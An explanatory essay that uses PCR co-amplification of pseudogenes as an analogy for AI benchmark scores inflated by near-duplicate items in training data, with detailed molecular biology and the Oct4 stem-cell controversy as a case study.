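# PCR Cross-Amplification of Pseudogenes as an Analogy for Benchmark Contamination by Near-Duplicates

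## What do PCR and an AI benchmark measure?

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) is a laboratory method that copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect and measure. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which developers and outside testers use to estimate how well a model performs at a skill such as programming or arithmetic. Both can give results that are too high, apparently for the same reason. A PCR test of one gene may also copy a pseudogene, a sequence that resembles the gene but usually does not do its job. Similarly, a benchmark may contain questions that closely resemble material from the model's training.

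### One cycle of PCR

A DNA molecule has two strands, each a chain of four kinds of chemical unit called bases (A, C, G and T). A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so the sequence of one strand determines the sequence of the other. PCR depends on this pairing. The reaction tube contains the sample, loose bases, a heat-resistant enzyme (DNA polymerase) that builds new strands, and a large supply of primers. A primer is a short piece of synthetic DNA that binds to one end of the target and sets where copying starts. *MIQE 2.0* (Bustin, Ruijter and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the reporting guidelines for quantitative PCR, recommends primers of 18 to 24 bases.

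Temperature changes drive each PCR cycle. In *Pseudogenes as Weaknesses of ACTB (Actb) and GAPDH (Gapdh)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2012) used a typical programme of forty cycles, each with 30 seconds at 95°C, 30 at 58°C and 30 at 72°C. At 95°C, the two strands of the template (the DNA molecule being copied) separate. At 58°C, the primers bind, one to each strand, at opposite ends of the target. At 72°C, the polymerase starts from each primer and adds the bases that pair with the old strand. The cycle thus turns one double-stranded template into two.

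The new molecules serve as templates in the next cycle, so the number of copies grows exponentially. Thirty perfect doublings turn a single molecule into 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, says PCR typically runs for 30 or 40 cycles and makes more than a billion copies. This is why PCR can measure a trace of DNA that no instrument could detect directly. Real reactions fall somewhat short of doubling each cycle, and they eventually level off. *Quantification Revisited* (Bustin, van den Hoff and colleagues, 2026) attributes this levelling off to reagents running down and the accumulated copies binding to each other instead of to primers.

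The primers alone determine the target. The polymerase extends any primer bound to a strand, whatever gene the strand came from.

### From RNA to a reading of gene activity

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a working product, most often a protein. To make the protein, the cell first transcribes the gene into an RNA copy. Most human genes contain stretches called introns, which the cell cuts out of this copy. The parts that remain are called exons, and the trimmed copy is messenger RNA (mRNA). A gene yields more mRNA when it is more active and none when it is silent, so the amount of its mRNA in a tissue indicates how active it is there.

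PCR copies DNA, so a laboratory that wants to measure mRNA must first convert it to DNA. The enzyme reverse transcriptase builds a strand of complementary DNA (cDNA) along each RNA molecule, and PCR then copies the cDNA. The combined method, RT-PCR, can detect the mRNA of a single cell, according to Sun and colleagues.

Modern instruments track the reaction by recording fluorescence at every cycle. The fluorescence comes from either a dye that glows when it binds double-stranded DNA or a probe, which is a fluorescently labeled piece of DNA that binds within the target. The quantification cycle, or Cq, is the cycle at which the signal crosses a set threshold. Software usually interpolates between cycles, so Cq can be a fraction such as 22.6. A sample with more starting material needs fewer doublings to reach the threshold, so laboratories read a lower Cq as more of the target. If one sample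 crosses at cycle 20 and another at cycle 23, and each cycle doubles the copies, the first sample began with eight times (2³) as many copies.

However, a Cq is intermediate data rather than a quantity, according to Bustin and colleagues in *MIQE 2.0*, because it also depends on where the analyst sets the threshold and how close the reaction comes to doubling each cycle. It also doesn't show which product was amplified, since with a dye, the growth curve of an unintended product looks like that of the intended one.

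Two samples may also give different readings because one tube received more RNA than the other, or because more of its RNA was successfully converted to DNA. Laboratories correct for this by also measuring a reference gene, whose activity should not change between the samples, and dividing the target's reading by the reference's. Suppose the target appears eight times as abundant in a tumour as in healthy tissue, and the reference gene appears four times as abundant. The tumour sample then probably contained about four times as much material, and the target gene is really about twice as active in the tumour. The two most common reference genes in human work are ACTB and GAPDH, but Sun and colleagues note that no reference gene is truly constant in all conditions.

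### Pseudogenes and where they come from

Two sequences are homologous if they descend from a common ancestral sequence. Homologous sequences often resemble each other closely, and biologists usually infer common descent from this resemblance. A pseudogene is homologous to a working gene but carries defects, such as a misplaced stop signal, that normally prevent it from producing the working protein.

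Processed pseudogenes form when an enzyme in the cell occasionally turns a gene's mRNA back into DNA, which then inserts elsewhere in the genome. The enzymes come from LINEs, a family of mobile DNA elements, according to *Comprehensive analysis of the pseudogenes of glycolytic enzymes in vertebrates*. The cell had already cut the introns out of the mRNA, so the inserted copy has none. It also lacks the promoter, the control sequence that starts transcription. For PCR, the missing introns matter most because they make a processed pseudogene look much like the cDNA that a laboratory makes on purpose.

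A duplicated pseudogene arises directly from DNA. The cell copies a stretch of chromosome twice, or two chromosomes exchange unequal pieces as egg or sperm cells form, leaving the genome with a spare gene. Mutations can then disable the spare without harming the organism. The pseudogene can keep its parent's introns, which make it easier to tell apart from cDNA. *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* also describes unitary pseudogenes, which it defines as ancestral genes that lost their function. The broken human gene for making vitamin C, for example, has no working parent in the human genome that it could be confused with in a PCR test.

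The human genome has about three pseudogenes for every four protein-coding genes. *GENCODE 2025* (Mudge, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2024), a report on the main catalogue of human and mouse genes, counts 14,703 human pseudogenes and 19,433 human protein-coding genes. *The annotation of GBA1 has been concealed by its protein-coding pseudogene GBAP1* (Gustavsson, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier release of the catalogue with nearly the same total, and classes 10,666 pseudogenes as processed and 3,565 as unprocessed, or duplicated. The pseudogenes shared on average 80% of their sequence with the protein-coding part of the parent gene.

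Some pairs are much more similar than the average. Oct4, a gene that embryonic stem cells need to remain able to form any tissue, has six known pseudogenes. *Human haematopoietic stem cells express Oct4 pseudogenes* (Redshaw and Strain, 2010) reports that all six are at least 84.7% identical to Oct4 and three are more than 97% identical. Reference genes have pseudogenes too. Sun and colleagues found 64 for ACTB and 67 for GAPDH in the human genome, but only 3 for HPRT1, a less popular reference gene. This kind of error can therefore affect the denominator of a normalised reading as well as the numerator.

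Many pseudogenes produce RNA and can therefore appear in RNA measurements, although biologists long assumed that most were silent. An inserted copy can produce RNA if it lands near an active promoter. Gustavsson and colleagues detected RNA from 64.7% of human pseudogenes in at least one tissue, and from about a quarter of them in an average tissue. They used only sequencing reads that matched a single place in the genome, so they probably missed some pseudogenes that are nearly identical to their parent genes.

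The label "pseudogene" is also not always final. Mudge and colleagues describe MYH16, a muscle gene that annotators long listed as a human pseudogene but have now reclassified as protein-coding. This hardly matters for PCR, because a laboratory measuring one sequence gets a wrong number if its primers also copy another, whether or not the other has a function.

### How a benchmark score arises

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on a huge amount of text. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next fragment more probable. In post-training, the developer trains the model on a smaller, more selective set of data, made up of questions with good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks that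 reward the model for success. Near-copies of a benchmark's questions can enter the data at either stage.

To score the trained model, a tester keeps its parameters fixed and gives it each item (one question or task). The tester checks multiple-choice answers against a key and runs the model's code for programming items against a set of checks. The score is the share of correct answers. Models often answer differently on each attempt, so some testers sample several answers per item and average the results.

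A benchmark's items stand in for a much larger class of problems, most of which nobody has written down. Let *p* be the probability that the model solves a problem drawn at random from that class. If the items are themselves random draws from the class, and neither they nor anything derived from them influenced the training, then the expected score equals *p*, and any single score differs from *p* only by sampling error. This error is easy to estimate. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model scored 55.3% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, with a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. A longer benchmark would shrink that error, but it would not help if the test items had leaked into the training data, because the score would no longer estimate *p*.

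### Contamination and the kinds of duplicate

Contamination means that the training data contains duplicates of test items. These duplicates can be more or less literal. For example, suppose a benchmark asks, "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" The answer is 11:05.

An exact duplicate is a training example that contains the item word for word, even if the formatting differs. For example, a web page might reprint the train question with different line breaks.

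A near-duplicate is a training example so similar to the item that a model that learns to solve the example can also solve the item. For example, "A bus leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" differs from the item by one word.

A semantic duplicate is a near-duplicate worded differently from the benchmark item: "Maria puts a roast in the oven at twenty to ten. It needs an hour and twenty-five minutes. At what time should she take it out?" This question shares almost no words with the item but requires the same calculation. A newspaper article about late trains shares the item's topic but is not a duplicate, because nobody could learn the calculation from it.

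Real cases are similar. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list of lists into one plain list. Spiesberger and colleagues found another function for the same task in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. The benchmark's solution works through a stack of unfinished lists, while the function in the training data calls itself on each inner list. The variable names and most of the lines differ, so a search for matching text would find little, yet a model that has learned either program can do the task.

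What counts as a "semantic duplicate" is partly a matter of choice. Spiesberger and colleagues also include a training example that poses a more general problem than the test item, if the same algorithm solves both. They note that other definitions exclude such examples. A count of duplicates is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the definition used.

### The common problem

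PCR and AI benchmarks both measure a quantity indirectly. A biologist uses fluorescence to estimate how many RNA molecules came from one gene, and a tester uses correct answers to estimate *p*. These inferences work only if nothing else produces the same signal, but in both fields something else can. Copies of a pseudogene glow as brightly as copies of the gene, and a model receives the same mark for an answer it took from a near-duplicate as for one it worked out afresh. We can call anything other than the target that produces the target's signal a "decoy", whether it is a pseudogene or a near-duplicate.

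It is unclear how closely pseudogene cross-amplification resembles benchmark contamination, and whether the checks biologists use to detect pseudogenes have useful counterparts for benchmarks. No published work appears to have made this comparison, so it has to rest on evidence that researchers in each field gathered for their own purposes.

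## How does a PCR primer come to count a pseudogene as the gene?

A primer can start a copy without matching the template perfectly, as long as enough of its bases pair to keep it attached. Both primers can therefore bind to a pseudogene that closely resembles its parent gene, and the reaction then copies the pseudogene along with the gene. Biologists call this co-amplification or cross-amplification.

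### Which mismatches a primer tolerates

The two ends of a DNA strand differ chemically, and biologists label them 5′ and 3′. The polymerase adds new bases only at the 3′ end of a primer, so a mismatch there interferes with copying far more than one at the 5′ end.

*Quantitating primer-template interactions using deconstructed PCR* (Kahsen, 2024) measured how often a primer with one wrong base starts a copy, compared with a perfectly matched primer. Each reaction contained one synthetic template and equal amounts of the two primers. At a binding temperature of 55°C, a primer with the wrong base next to its 3′ end started about one copy for every hundred started by the perfect primer. With the wrong base near the 5′ end, it started 15 to 27. At 45°C, these figures rose to between 9 and 17 for the 3′ mismatch and about 65 for the 5′ mismatch. A laboratory that lowers the temperature to get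 more product therefore also increases copying from poorer matches.

In those reactions, a better primer was competing for the same template. With a pseudogene, one primer can bind several templates, and no better primer competes for the imperfect ones. Kahsen also mixed a single primer with equal amounts of ten templates, one a perfect match and nine with one mismatch each. Together, the nine mismatched templates produced about six times as many copies as the perfect match. They would have produced nine times as many if the mismatches had made no difference, so each was copied roughly two-thirds as often as the perfect match. The primers had 20 minutes to bind in each of the first two cycles, compared with about 30 seconds in an ordinary programme, which may have helped the weaker matches.

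A mismatch matters mainly in the first two cycles. Each new strand begins with the primer, so that end carries the primer's sequence instead of the template's. *A novel metric to improve mismatched primer selection and quantification accuracy* explains that from the third cycle on, the primers match the new copies perfectly, and the measured efficiency can be close to 100%. A normal-looking growth curve is therefore no evidence that the primers matched the original template.

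Boyle, Dallaire and MacKay (2009), in *Evaluation of the impact of single nucleotide polymorphisms and primer mismatches*, tested the effect of mismatches with 24 primer pairs and three variants of a white spruce gene. Mismatched primers amplified as efficiently as perfectly matched ones but gave lower molecule counts. The ratio of the two counts hardly changed as the starting amount rose from 50 molecules to 50 million.

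A short sum shows why the ratio stays constant. Let *m* be the chance that the primer starts a copy on an original pseudogene template, relative to a perfect match, and let B₀ be the number of those templates. If everything else doubles perfectly, the first of *n* cycles makes *m*B₀ copies, which double in each of the remaining *n* − 1 cycles. The second cycle makes another *m*B₀ copies from the originals, and these double *n* − 2 times, and so on. The total is *m*B₀(2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻² + … + 1), or almost exactly *m*B₀ × 2ⁿ, which is about as much product as *m*B₀ perfectly matched templates would yield. If *m* is 0.2, a thousand pseudogene molecules are counted as two hundred molecules of the gene.

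The value of *m* is hard to predict from the sequence alone. In the spruce experiments, it was close to 1 for mismatches at the 5′ end and between 0.2 and 0.7 for those in the middle. Two primers with 3′ mismatches gave values of 0.021 and 0.019 with one manufacturer's reagents, but 0.40 and 0.52 with another's. When Boyle and colleagues used both primers together, the effects multiplied, and with the first reagents the count fell to about one in two thousand. *Missing the Match Might Not Cost You the Game*, a study of hepatitis A virus, found that one mismatch at the very last base of a primer lowered the reading only 1.7-fold, while three mismatches at that end lowered it 232-fold. A single mismatch, even in the most sensitive position, is therefore weak protection against counting a pseudogene.

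### Two templates, one reading

Suppose that a reaction starts with N₀ copies of one template and that a fraction E of the templates produces a copy in each cycle. After *n* cycles, the number of copies is

N = N₀(1 + E)ⁿ.

Now suppose the tube contains A₀ copies of the target and B₀ copies of a decoy, here a pseudogene. If the primers match the decoy imperfectly, B₀ stands for the reduced number *m*B₀. The instrument records the fluorescence of both products together:

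N = A₀(1 + E_A)ⁿ + B₀(1 + E_B)ⁿ.

If the two efficiencies are equal, this becomes

N = A₀(1 + E)ⁿ × (1 + B₀/A₀).

The reading is too high by a factor of 1 + B₀/A₀, regardless of the number of cycles. PCR multiplies the target and the decoy at the same rate, so their proportions stay as they were at the start.

The extra templates also bring the signal to the threshold sooner. Cq falls by log(1 + B₀/A₀) / log(1 + E), which gives the following shifts when each cycle doubles the copies:

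| Decoy templates per target template | Reading relative to the true amount | Change in Cq |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 9 | 10 | −3.32 |

With equal amounts of target and decoy, the reading is twice what it should be and Cq comes one cycle early. Smaller errors are easy to overlook. *Identification of genes for normalization of real-time RT-PCR data in breast carcinomas* (Lyng, Lænkholm and colleagues, 2008) gives half a cycle as the accepted technical variation in RT-PCR, and a decoy that inflated the reading by 40% would shift Cq by slightly less than that. If the gene is silent, A₀ is zero and the whole signal comes from the pseudogene, so the laboratory reports activity in a gene that has none.

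Polz and Cavanaugh (1998), in *Bias in Template-to-Product Ratios in Multitemplate PCR*, confirmed that templates copied with equal efficiency keep their starting proportions. They studied a gene that all bacteria carry, which biologists copy from seawater or soil to estimate how common each species is. They made two templates from the *E. coli* version that had identical primer sites and differed only in a six-base tag. They mixed them in ratios from 1:1 to 1:20, and after 25 cycles the product ratios matched the starting ratios almost exactly.

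### When one template copies faster

The proportions change with each cycle if the two templates have different efficiencies. Let *r* be the decoy's growth per cycle divided by the target's, (1 + E_B)/(1 + E_A). After *n* cycles, the reading is too high by a factor of 1 + (B₀/A₀)*r*ⁿ.

Polz and Cavanaugh produced such a difference by changing one base in each primer site, so that one template had a G or C where the other had an A or T. The primer mixture included a perfect match for each template, but the primers for the G/C template bound more tightly because a G–C pair has three hydrogen bonds and an A–T pair has two. From a 1:1 mixture of templates, the average ratio of the products rose to 1.4 after 15 cycles, 1.7 after 25 and 2.2 after 35.

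A constant advantage of about 2.3% per cycle reproduces these figures, because 1.023 raised to the powers 15, 25 and 35 gives 1.41, 1.77 and 2.22. Efficiencies of 90% and 94.4% would produce this advantage, and few laboratories would notice the gap when testing each template separately. If a pseudogene had this advantage over an equally abundant gene, the reading after 35 cycles would be 3.2 times the true value instead of twice. If the pseudogene grew 5% less per cycle than the gene, the error would shrink to a factor of about 1.3 after 25 cycles.

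The advantage need not stay constant. In another experiment, Polz and Cavanaugh mixed equal amounts of whole DNA from three bacterial species. The ratio of *Bacillus subtilis* product to *Vibrio fischeri* product was 1.3 after 5 cycles, 1.7 after 10 and 2.3 after 25. These ratios imply an advantage of about 5.4% per cycle over the first ten cycles but only 3.4% averaged over all 25. The drop would make sense if the primers were most selective while they were still binding to the original DNA. However, the 25-cycle reactions also began with a fiftieth as much DNA, so the lower average may not be due to the extra cycles alone.

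Sequences with identical primer sites can also differ in efficiency. *Vibrio fischeri* consistently yielded more product than *Vibrio anguillarum*, although their primer sites are the same. In *Predicting sequence-specific amplification efficiency in multi-template PCR with deep learning*, Gimpel, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 12,000 random synthetic sequences that shared their primer sites. About 2% of them amplified very poorly, some so poorly that their share of the product halved every three cycles. The main cause appears to be that part of such a sequence pairs with the primer site on its own strand and blocks the primer. Bases between the primers may therefore make a pseudogene amplify more or less efficiently than the gene.

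### Why repeating the run does not help

Polz and Cavanaugh distinguish two sources of distorted proportions. PCR selection favours the same template every time because of properties of the templates, such as how tightly they bind the primers. In PCR drift, chance partly determines which templates the primers reach in the first cycles, when only a few template molecules are present, and later cycles multiply the result. Drift differs from tube to tube, so averaging several tubes reduces it.

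Their replicates showed both. Five tubes from the same three-species mixture gave *Bacillus*-to-*fischeri* ratios of 2.3, 2.2, 2.5, 2.0 and 3.5, when the correct ratio was 1. The fifth tube looks like drift, while the other four agree well but are all wrong by a factor of two or more. A biologist who ran only these tubes, without knowing the mixture's composition, would have taken the agreement as a sign of quality. The paper concludes that PCR has "relatively high precision but potentially low accuracy".

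Co-amplification of a pseudogene is like selection in this respect. Every replicate uses the same primers and template mixture, so each contains the same error. More replicates only narrow the error bars around the wrong number, and exposing the error requires a different kind of control.

Saturation causes a further distortion late in the reaction. An abundant product stops growing when it reaches its maximum concentration while a scarcer one catches up, so the proportions drift towards 1:1 whatever they were at the start. This hardly affects Cq, which the instrument reads while the signal is still growing exponentially. It matters more when a laboratory runs the reaction to the end and judges the amount of product from a stained band on a gel. Sun and colleagues deliberately ran forty cycles so that the real product would level off and any pseudogene product would have time to become visible.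 They recommend fewer than thirty cycles for actual measurements with their primers.

### How many decoys a primer can meet

Human ACTB and GAPDH have 64 and 67 pseudogenes, far fewer than the same genes have in rodents. Sun and colleagues found 197 pseudogenes for Gapdh, the mouse version of GAPDH. The total depends on the criteria, and they included only sequences with more than 80% identity to the gene's mRNA and a high overall similarity score. An earlier study they cite found 166.

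For primer design, the pseudogenes' similarity to the mRNA matters more than their number. Human GAPDH mRNA begins with 26 bases that none of its pseudogenes share, which leaves room for one specific primer. ACTB mRNA has no unique stretch long enough for a primer, so Sun and colleagues had to use the regions with the most mismatches. For mouse Gapdh they found no usable region, because many of the pseudogenes are identical or almost identical to the mRNA along its whole length. They also checked published primers for these genes from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and according to the prediction software, every one would amplify pseudogenes too.

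The rat genome is worse still, with 329 Gapdh pseudogenes. In *Validation of four reference genes for quantitative mRNA expression studies*, Walder, Wattiez and colleagues (2014) used a program to search the genome for everything a published pair of rat Gapdh primers should amplify. The primers were meant to produce a single product of 100 bases, but the program predicted 53 products of exactly that length and 18 more of between 75 and 120 bases, from 16 different chromosomes. Checking the product's size or looking for a single band on a gel would not have revealed the problem. Walder and colleagues also surveyed studies of pain in rats and found 216 that relied on a single reference gene, which was Gapdh in 104 of them.

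A match in the genome causes an error only if the pseudogene is also in the tube. It can get there if the cell transcribes it, because reverse transcriptase then turns its RNA into cDNA along with the gene's. It can also get there if some of the cell's DNA survives RNA purification. Laboratories usually guard against leftover DNA by placing the two primers in different exons, so that the gene's introns make its genomic copy too long to amplify or at least visibly longer than the cDNA. This fails with processed pseudogenes, which yield a product of the same size as the cDNA.

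The size of the error depends on B₀/A₀, so the gene with the most pseudogenes does not always have the largest error. Suppose that a mouse cell contains 1,000 molecules of Gapdh mRNA and that all of them become cDNA. The cell has two copies of each chromosome and therefore about 394 Gapdh pseudogene templates in its DNA. If all this DNA stayed in the sample and amplified as efficiently as the cDNA, the reading would be 39% too high. If the laboratory first removed 99% of the DNA, the error would fall to 0.4%. With no DNA removed, the reading for a gene with only ten mRNA molecules per cell and a single pseudogene would be 20% too high. The real errors from leftover DNA are probably smaller, because Sun and colleagues note that tightly wound chromosomal DNA is harder to amplify than cDNA. Removing DNA does not prevent errors from transcribed pseudogenes, because their RNA stays in the sample.

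Choosing a different reference gene reduces the risk but may not remove it. Sun and colleagues suggest HPRT1, whose three pseudogenes lack parts of the mRNA where specific primers can bind. But Valadan, Hedayatizadeh-Omran and colleagues (2015) warn in *Data supporting the design and evaluation of a universal primer pair* that primers placed elsewhere in HPRT1 can still co-amplify the pseudogenes.

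### Primers that should have been specific

Even carefully designed primers can fail, as happened with the gene YBX3. This gene, which helps to control cell growth, has one processed pseudogene that is 95% identical to it in the protein-coding part. Dupasquier, Delmarcelle and colleagues (2014, *Validation of housekeeping gene and impact on normalized gene expression*) had reported that YBX3 was unusually active in kidney tumours before they realised that their primers also fitted the pseudogene. They then designed a new pair. One of the new primers matched both sequences perfectly, but the other differed from the pseudogene at four bases, two of them at the sensitive 3′ end. The software predicted that the new pair would be specific to YBX3.

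In the laboratory, the new primers still amplified the pseudogene from genomic DNA, with an efficiency of 82% compared with 96% for the old pair. Over thirty cycles that difference would leave about a ninth as much pseudogene product, so the new primers are better but still not specific to the gene. The lower efficiency is somewhat surprising, since Boyle and colleagues found that mismatches reduce the number of molecules that start copying but do not change the later efficiency. However, the spruce experiments had at most one mismatch per primer, and four may have a different effect.

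In the tumour study, Dupasquier and colleagues measured YBX3 in 16 tumours and in healthy tissue from the same patients. The old and new primers gave similar results in most cases, either because the pseudogene was mostly silent in these tissues and little genomic DNA remained, or because both pairs amplified it to a similar extent.

### Decoys that lower the reading

Unwanted DNA can also make a reading too low. Lyng and colleagues tested primers for four reference genes they wanted to use in breast cancer research. Two of the genes, ACTB and RPLP0, have pseudogenes, but the primers for both genes gave no signal with pure genomic DNA, so they passed by the usual standard.

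The team then diluted cDNA in steps of ten, once in water and once in genomic DNA. In water, each tenfold dilution of RPLP0 delayed reaching the threshold by about 3.6 cycles, as expected. In genomic DNA, the delay was 5.7 cycles. An analyst who assumed the normal efficiency would have taken each tenfold dilution for a nearly fortyfold one. The efficiency calculated from these delays fell from about 90% to 50% for RPLP0, and ACTB's fell from about 90% to 60%. The other two genes, TBP and PUM1, have no close pseudogenes and were unaffected.

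Lyng and colleagues attribute the loss to competition. Primers bind to the pseudogenes in the genomic DNA and the polymerase extends them, which uses up primers without adding fluorescence. This matters more the scarcer the real cDNA is. The equations above do not cover this case. They assume that target and decoy amplify independently and both contribute to the signal, but here the decoy only reduces E_A.

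### When the error is in the reference gene

If the primers for a reference gene also copy a pseudogene, the denominator of the normalised reading is too large and the target gene appears less active than it is. Javadirad, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020), in *The pseudogene problem and RT-qPCR data normalization*, describe this error as a falsely low Cq for the reference gene.

In the earlier example, the target read eight times higher in the tumour and the reference gene four times higher, so the target was really twice as active. Now suppose that the tumour also transcribes a pseudogene of the reference gene, which is silent in the healthy tissue, and that it produces as much RNA as the reference gene itself. The reference reading doubles, from four times the healthy level to eight. With doubling in each cycle, the Cq values might be:

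| | Healthy tissue | Tumour, reference gene alone | Tumour, reference gene and pseudogene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target Cq | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| Reference Cq | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Target Cq minus reference Cq | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Calculated target activity (healthy = 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The doubling of the target's activity no longer appears in the result, even though the laboratory measured the target correctly. Every other gene the laboratory normalised with the same reference would also appear half as active as it was.

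The error would have cancelled out if the pseudogene had made up the same share of the reference signal in both tissues. But there is little reason to expect that share to stay fixed between samples, because a pseudogene is usually elsewhere in the genome, under different control sequences, and the amount of leftover DNA varies from one purification to the next.

The usual way of choosing a reference gene offers limited protection against pseudogenes. Laboratories measure several candidates in all their samples and use software to pick those whose readings vary least. Javadirad and colleagues did this for thyroid cancer, and the software ranked ACTB and SYMPK as the most stable pair. They rejected ACTB because it has pseudogenes and recommended SYMPK alone, which has none. They did not show that the pseudogenes had contributed to the ACTB signal in their samples, so the rejection was a precaution.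 However, a stable reading could not have ruled out a contribution from pseudogenes, because the combined signal from a gene and its pseudogenes can also be stable.

A reference gene can be unreliable for reasons other than pseudogenes. When Dupasquier and colleagues replaced ACTB with two more stable reference genes, the apparent activity of YBX3 in one tumour fell from 11.8 times the healthy level to half the healthy level. They attribute the change to variation in ACTB's own activity between tumours. The Cq values alone could not have been used to distinguish this variation from the effect of a pseudogene.

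## How do laboratories find out that a pseudogene was counted?

Growth curves and Cq values do not show which sequence a reaction copied, so laboratories need other ways to detect a pseudogene. The gene Oct4 is a useful example because biologists disagreed for years about whether adult tissues use it and tried many checks.

### The Oct4 case

Biologists had long known Oct4 as a marker of embryonic stem cells. Roberts noted in *Adult stem cells lack key marker* (October 2007) that more than 50 recent papers had also reported it in adult stem cells, from tissues including skin, brain and blood, so it looked like a possible marker of stem cells in general. But many of the studies relied on RT-PCR alone, and any of Oct4's six pseudogenes could have produced the signal.

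Redshaw and Strain tried to confirm the finding in blood-forming stem cells from umbilical cord blood. They used a published primer pair that should give a 577-base product, and the stem cells produced a band of that length on a gel. They then tried the same primers on healthy and diseased liver cells and three unrelated cell lines, in which they expected no Oct4 activity. All of these gave the same band.

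Either Oct4 was active in liver too, as an earlier paper had reported for some liver cells, or the primers were copying something else. Redshaw and Strain took primer sequences from five publications and ran them through BLAST, a program that searches a database for matching sequences. All the primers matched at least one pseudogene as well as Oct4.

Another group had meanwhile published primers that were supposed to exclude the pseudogenes. These also gave the expected 647-base band in both the stem cells and the unrelated cell lines. Redshaw and Strain therefore sequenced the products. Their positive control was embryonal carcinoma cells, a type of tumour cell in which Oct4 is active. The product from these cells matched Oct4 at every base. The product from the cord-blood cells was only 97.6% identical to Oct4, but 99.5% to 99.8% identical to pseudogenes on chromosomes 1, 10 and 12. The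 two cell-line products they list were also pseudogene sequences.

The supposedly specific primers probably failed because of an outdated database entry. One of them lacked a G that appears in the current Oct4 sequence. Redshaw and Strain suspect that the designers worked from an older version of the sequence, which was replaced in August 2004.

Sequencing could not rule out that the pseudogene product had hidden a small amount of the real one, which could happen if the cells contained far more pseudogene RNA than Oct4 RNA. Redshaw and Strain therefore tested whether the cells could switch Oct4 on at all. They added DNA in which the Oct4 promoter controls the gene for a green fluorescent protein, so any cell able to activate Oct4 should glow. The carcinoma cells glowed, but the cord-blood cells and the other cell lines stayed dark. The cord-blood cells did glow when a different promoter controlled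 the fluorescent gene, which showed that the method worked in them. However, only about 30% of them glowed, so the test could have missed a small group of cells with active Oct4.

Redshaw and Strain had treated their RNA with DNase, an enzyme that destroys DNA, so the pseudogene products probably came from RNA that the cells had transcribed from the pseudogenes, not from leftover chromosomal DNA.

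### Mice without the gene

The 2007 study that Roberts describes, by Christopher Lengner and colleagues, tested whether adult tissues need Oct4. The team deleted the gene from selected tissues in mice and then stressed those tissues so that their stem cells had to regenerate them. Liver, skin, intestine, brain and bone marrow all recovered normally.

The team also looked for Oct4 activity directly. Like earlier researchers, they found a weak RT-PCR signal in various tissues, but it often appeared only after 30 or 40 cycles, and they attributed it to pseudogenes. An antibody against the Oct4 protein stained some cells, but it did so equally in tissue from mice with and without the gene. It also stained the cytoplasm, although Oct4 works in the nucleus. Finally, they bred mice whose cells make green fluorescent protein wherever Oct4 is active, and found no green cells among the millions they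 sorted.

A signal that late means the reaction began with very few molecules. Bustin and colleagues calculate in *MIQE 2.0* that a reaction with 90% efficiency crosses the threshold at cycle 35 if it began with ten copies. By the same arithmetic, a reaction that crosses at cycle 30 began with about 250. Stray pseudogene copies could easily account for so few copies, but so could a few cells in which Oct4 is active.

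James Trosko, who studies adult stem cells in cancer, raised this second possibility. He told Roberts that a few stem cells could have escaped both the deletion and the introduction of the fluorescent protein, and that these cells could explain the weak signals. *Very small embryonic-like stem cells are involved in pancreatic regeneration* recounts a similar objection by Berg and Goodell, who suggested that the deletion might have worked only in the stem cells' more specialised descendants. Another critic, Pranela Rameshwar, suggested that other proteins might have taken over Oct4's role in the altered mice.

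Trosko's objection is hard to rule out by sorting more cells, because the supposed exceptions may be very rare. But if escaped stem cells had rebuilt the tissues, the regenerated cells should have inherited an intact Oct4 gene from them. The objection is also weaker against the cord-blood result, where sequencing identified the source of the signal rather than just failing to find Oct4.

Reports of Oct4 in adult cells continued after the deletion study. *Phenotypical and ultrastructural features of Oct4-positive cells in the adult mouse lung* accepts that adult stem cells can do without the gene but maintains that some adult cells express it at a low level. Both can be true, because a tissue may use a gene it doesn't need, and deleting the gene tests only the need.

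The RT-PCR signal can mislead even when it comes from Oct4. Cells can cut and join one gene's RNA into different versions. Oct4 has at least three, of which only OCT4A maintains embryonic stem cells. *Isoforms of OCT4 Contribute to the Confusing Diversity in Stem Cell Biology* found that most studies that reported Oct4 in adult stem cells had neither excluded pseudogenes nor distinguished the versions. In one study it reviews, bone marrow cells contained a fifth as much OCT4A as OCT4B, so primers that fit both would mostly have measured OCT4B.

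### Searching the genome for other matches

A laboratory can check its primers against a genome database before ordering them. The search costs almost nothing and would have raised doubts about all the Oct4 primers that Redshaw and Strain looked up, but it is only as reliable as the sequence in the database, as the missing G shows. The DNA of the person or animal under study may also differ from the reference sequence where a primer binds, so Bustin and colleagues advise checking databases of known variants too.

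A search also cannot reliably predict how well an imperfect match will amplify. The redesigned YBX3 primers passed the software's check but still amplified the pseudogene from genomic DNA.

Running the primers on pure genomic DNA is therefore a useful second step. If the primers lie in different exons, a product of the cDNA's length points to a processed pseudogene. This test can reveal a pseudogene whether or not the cells transcribe it, since it is in the genome either way. A blank result is not conclusive, however. Lyng and colleagues' primers gave no signal with genomic DNA, yet they apparently still bound to pseudogenes, leaving too few free primers when the real cDNA was scarce.

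### The control without reverse transcriptase

Genomic DNA often survives RNA purification. *Reporting quality of quantitative polymerase chain reaction (qPCR) methods in scientific publications* (Drude, Baselly and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of one commercial kit in which RNA made up, on average, 50% to 80% of the purified material. To measure how much this DNA contributes to the PCR product, a laboratory prepares a second tube of the same RNA without reverse transcriptase (RT). Without the enzyme, no RNA becomes cDNA, so any product must come from DNA.

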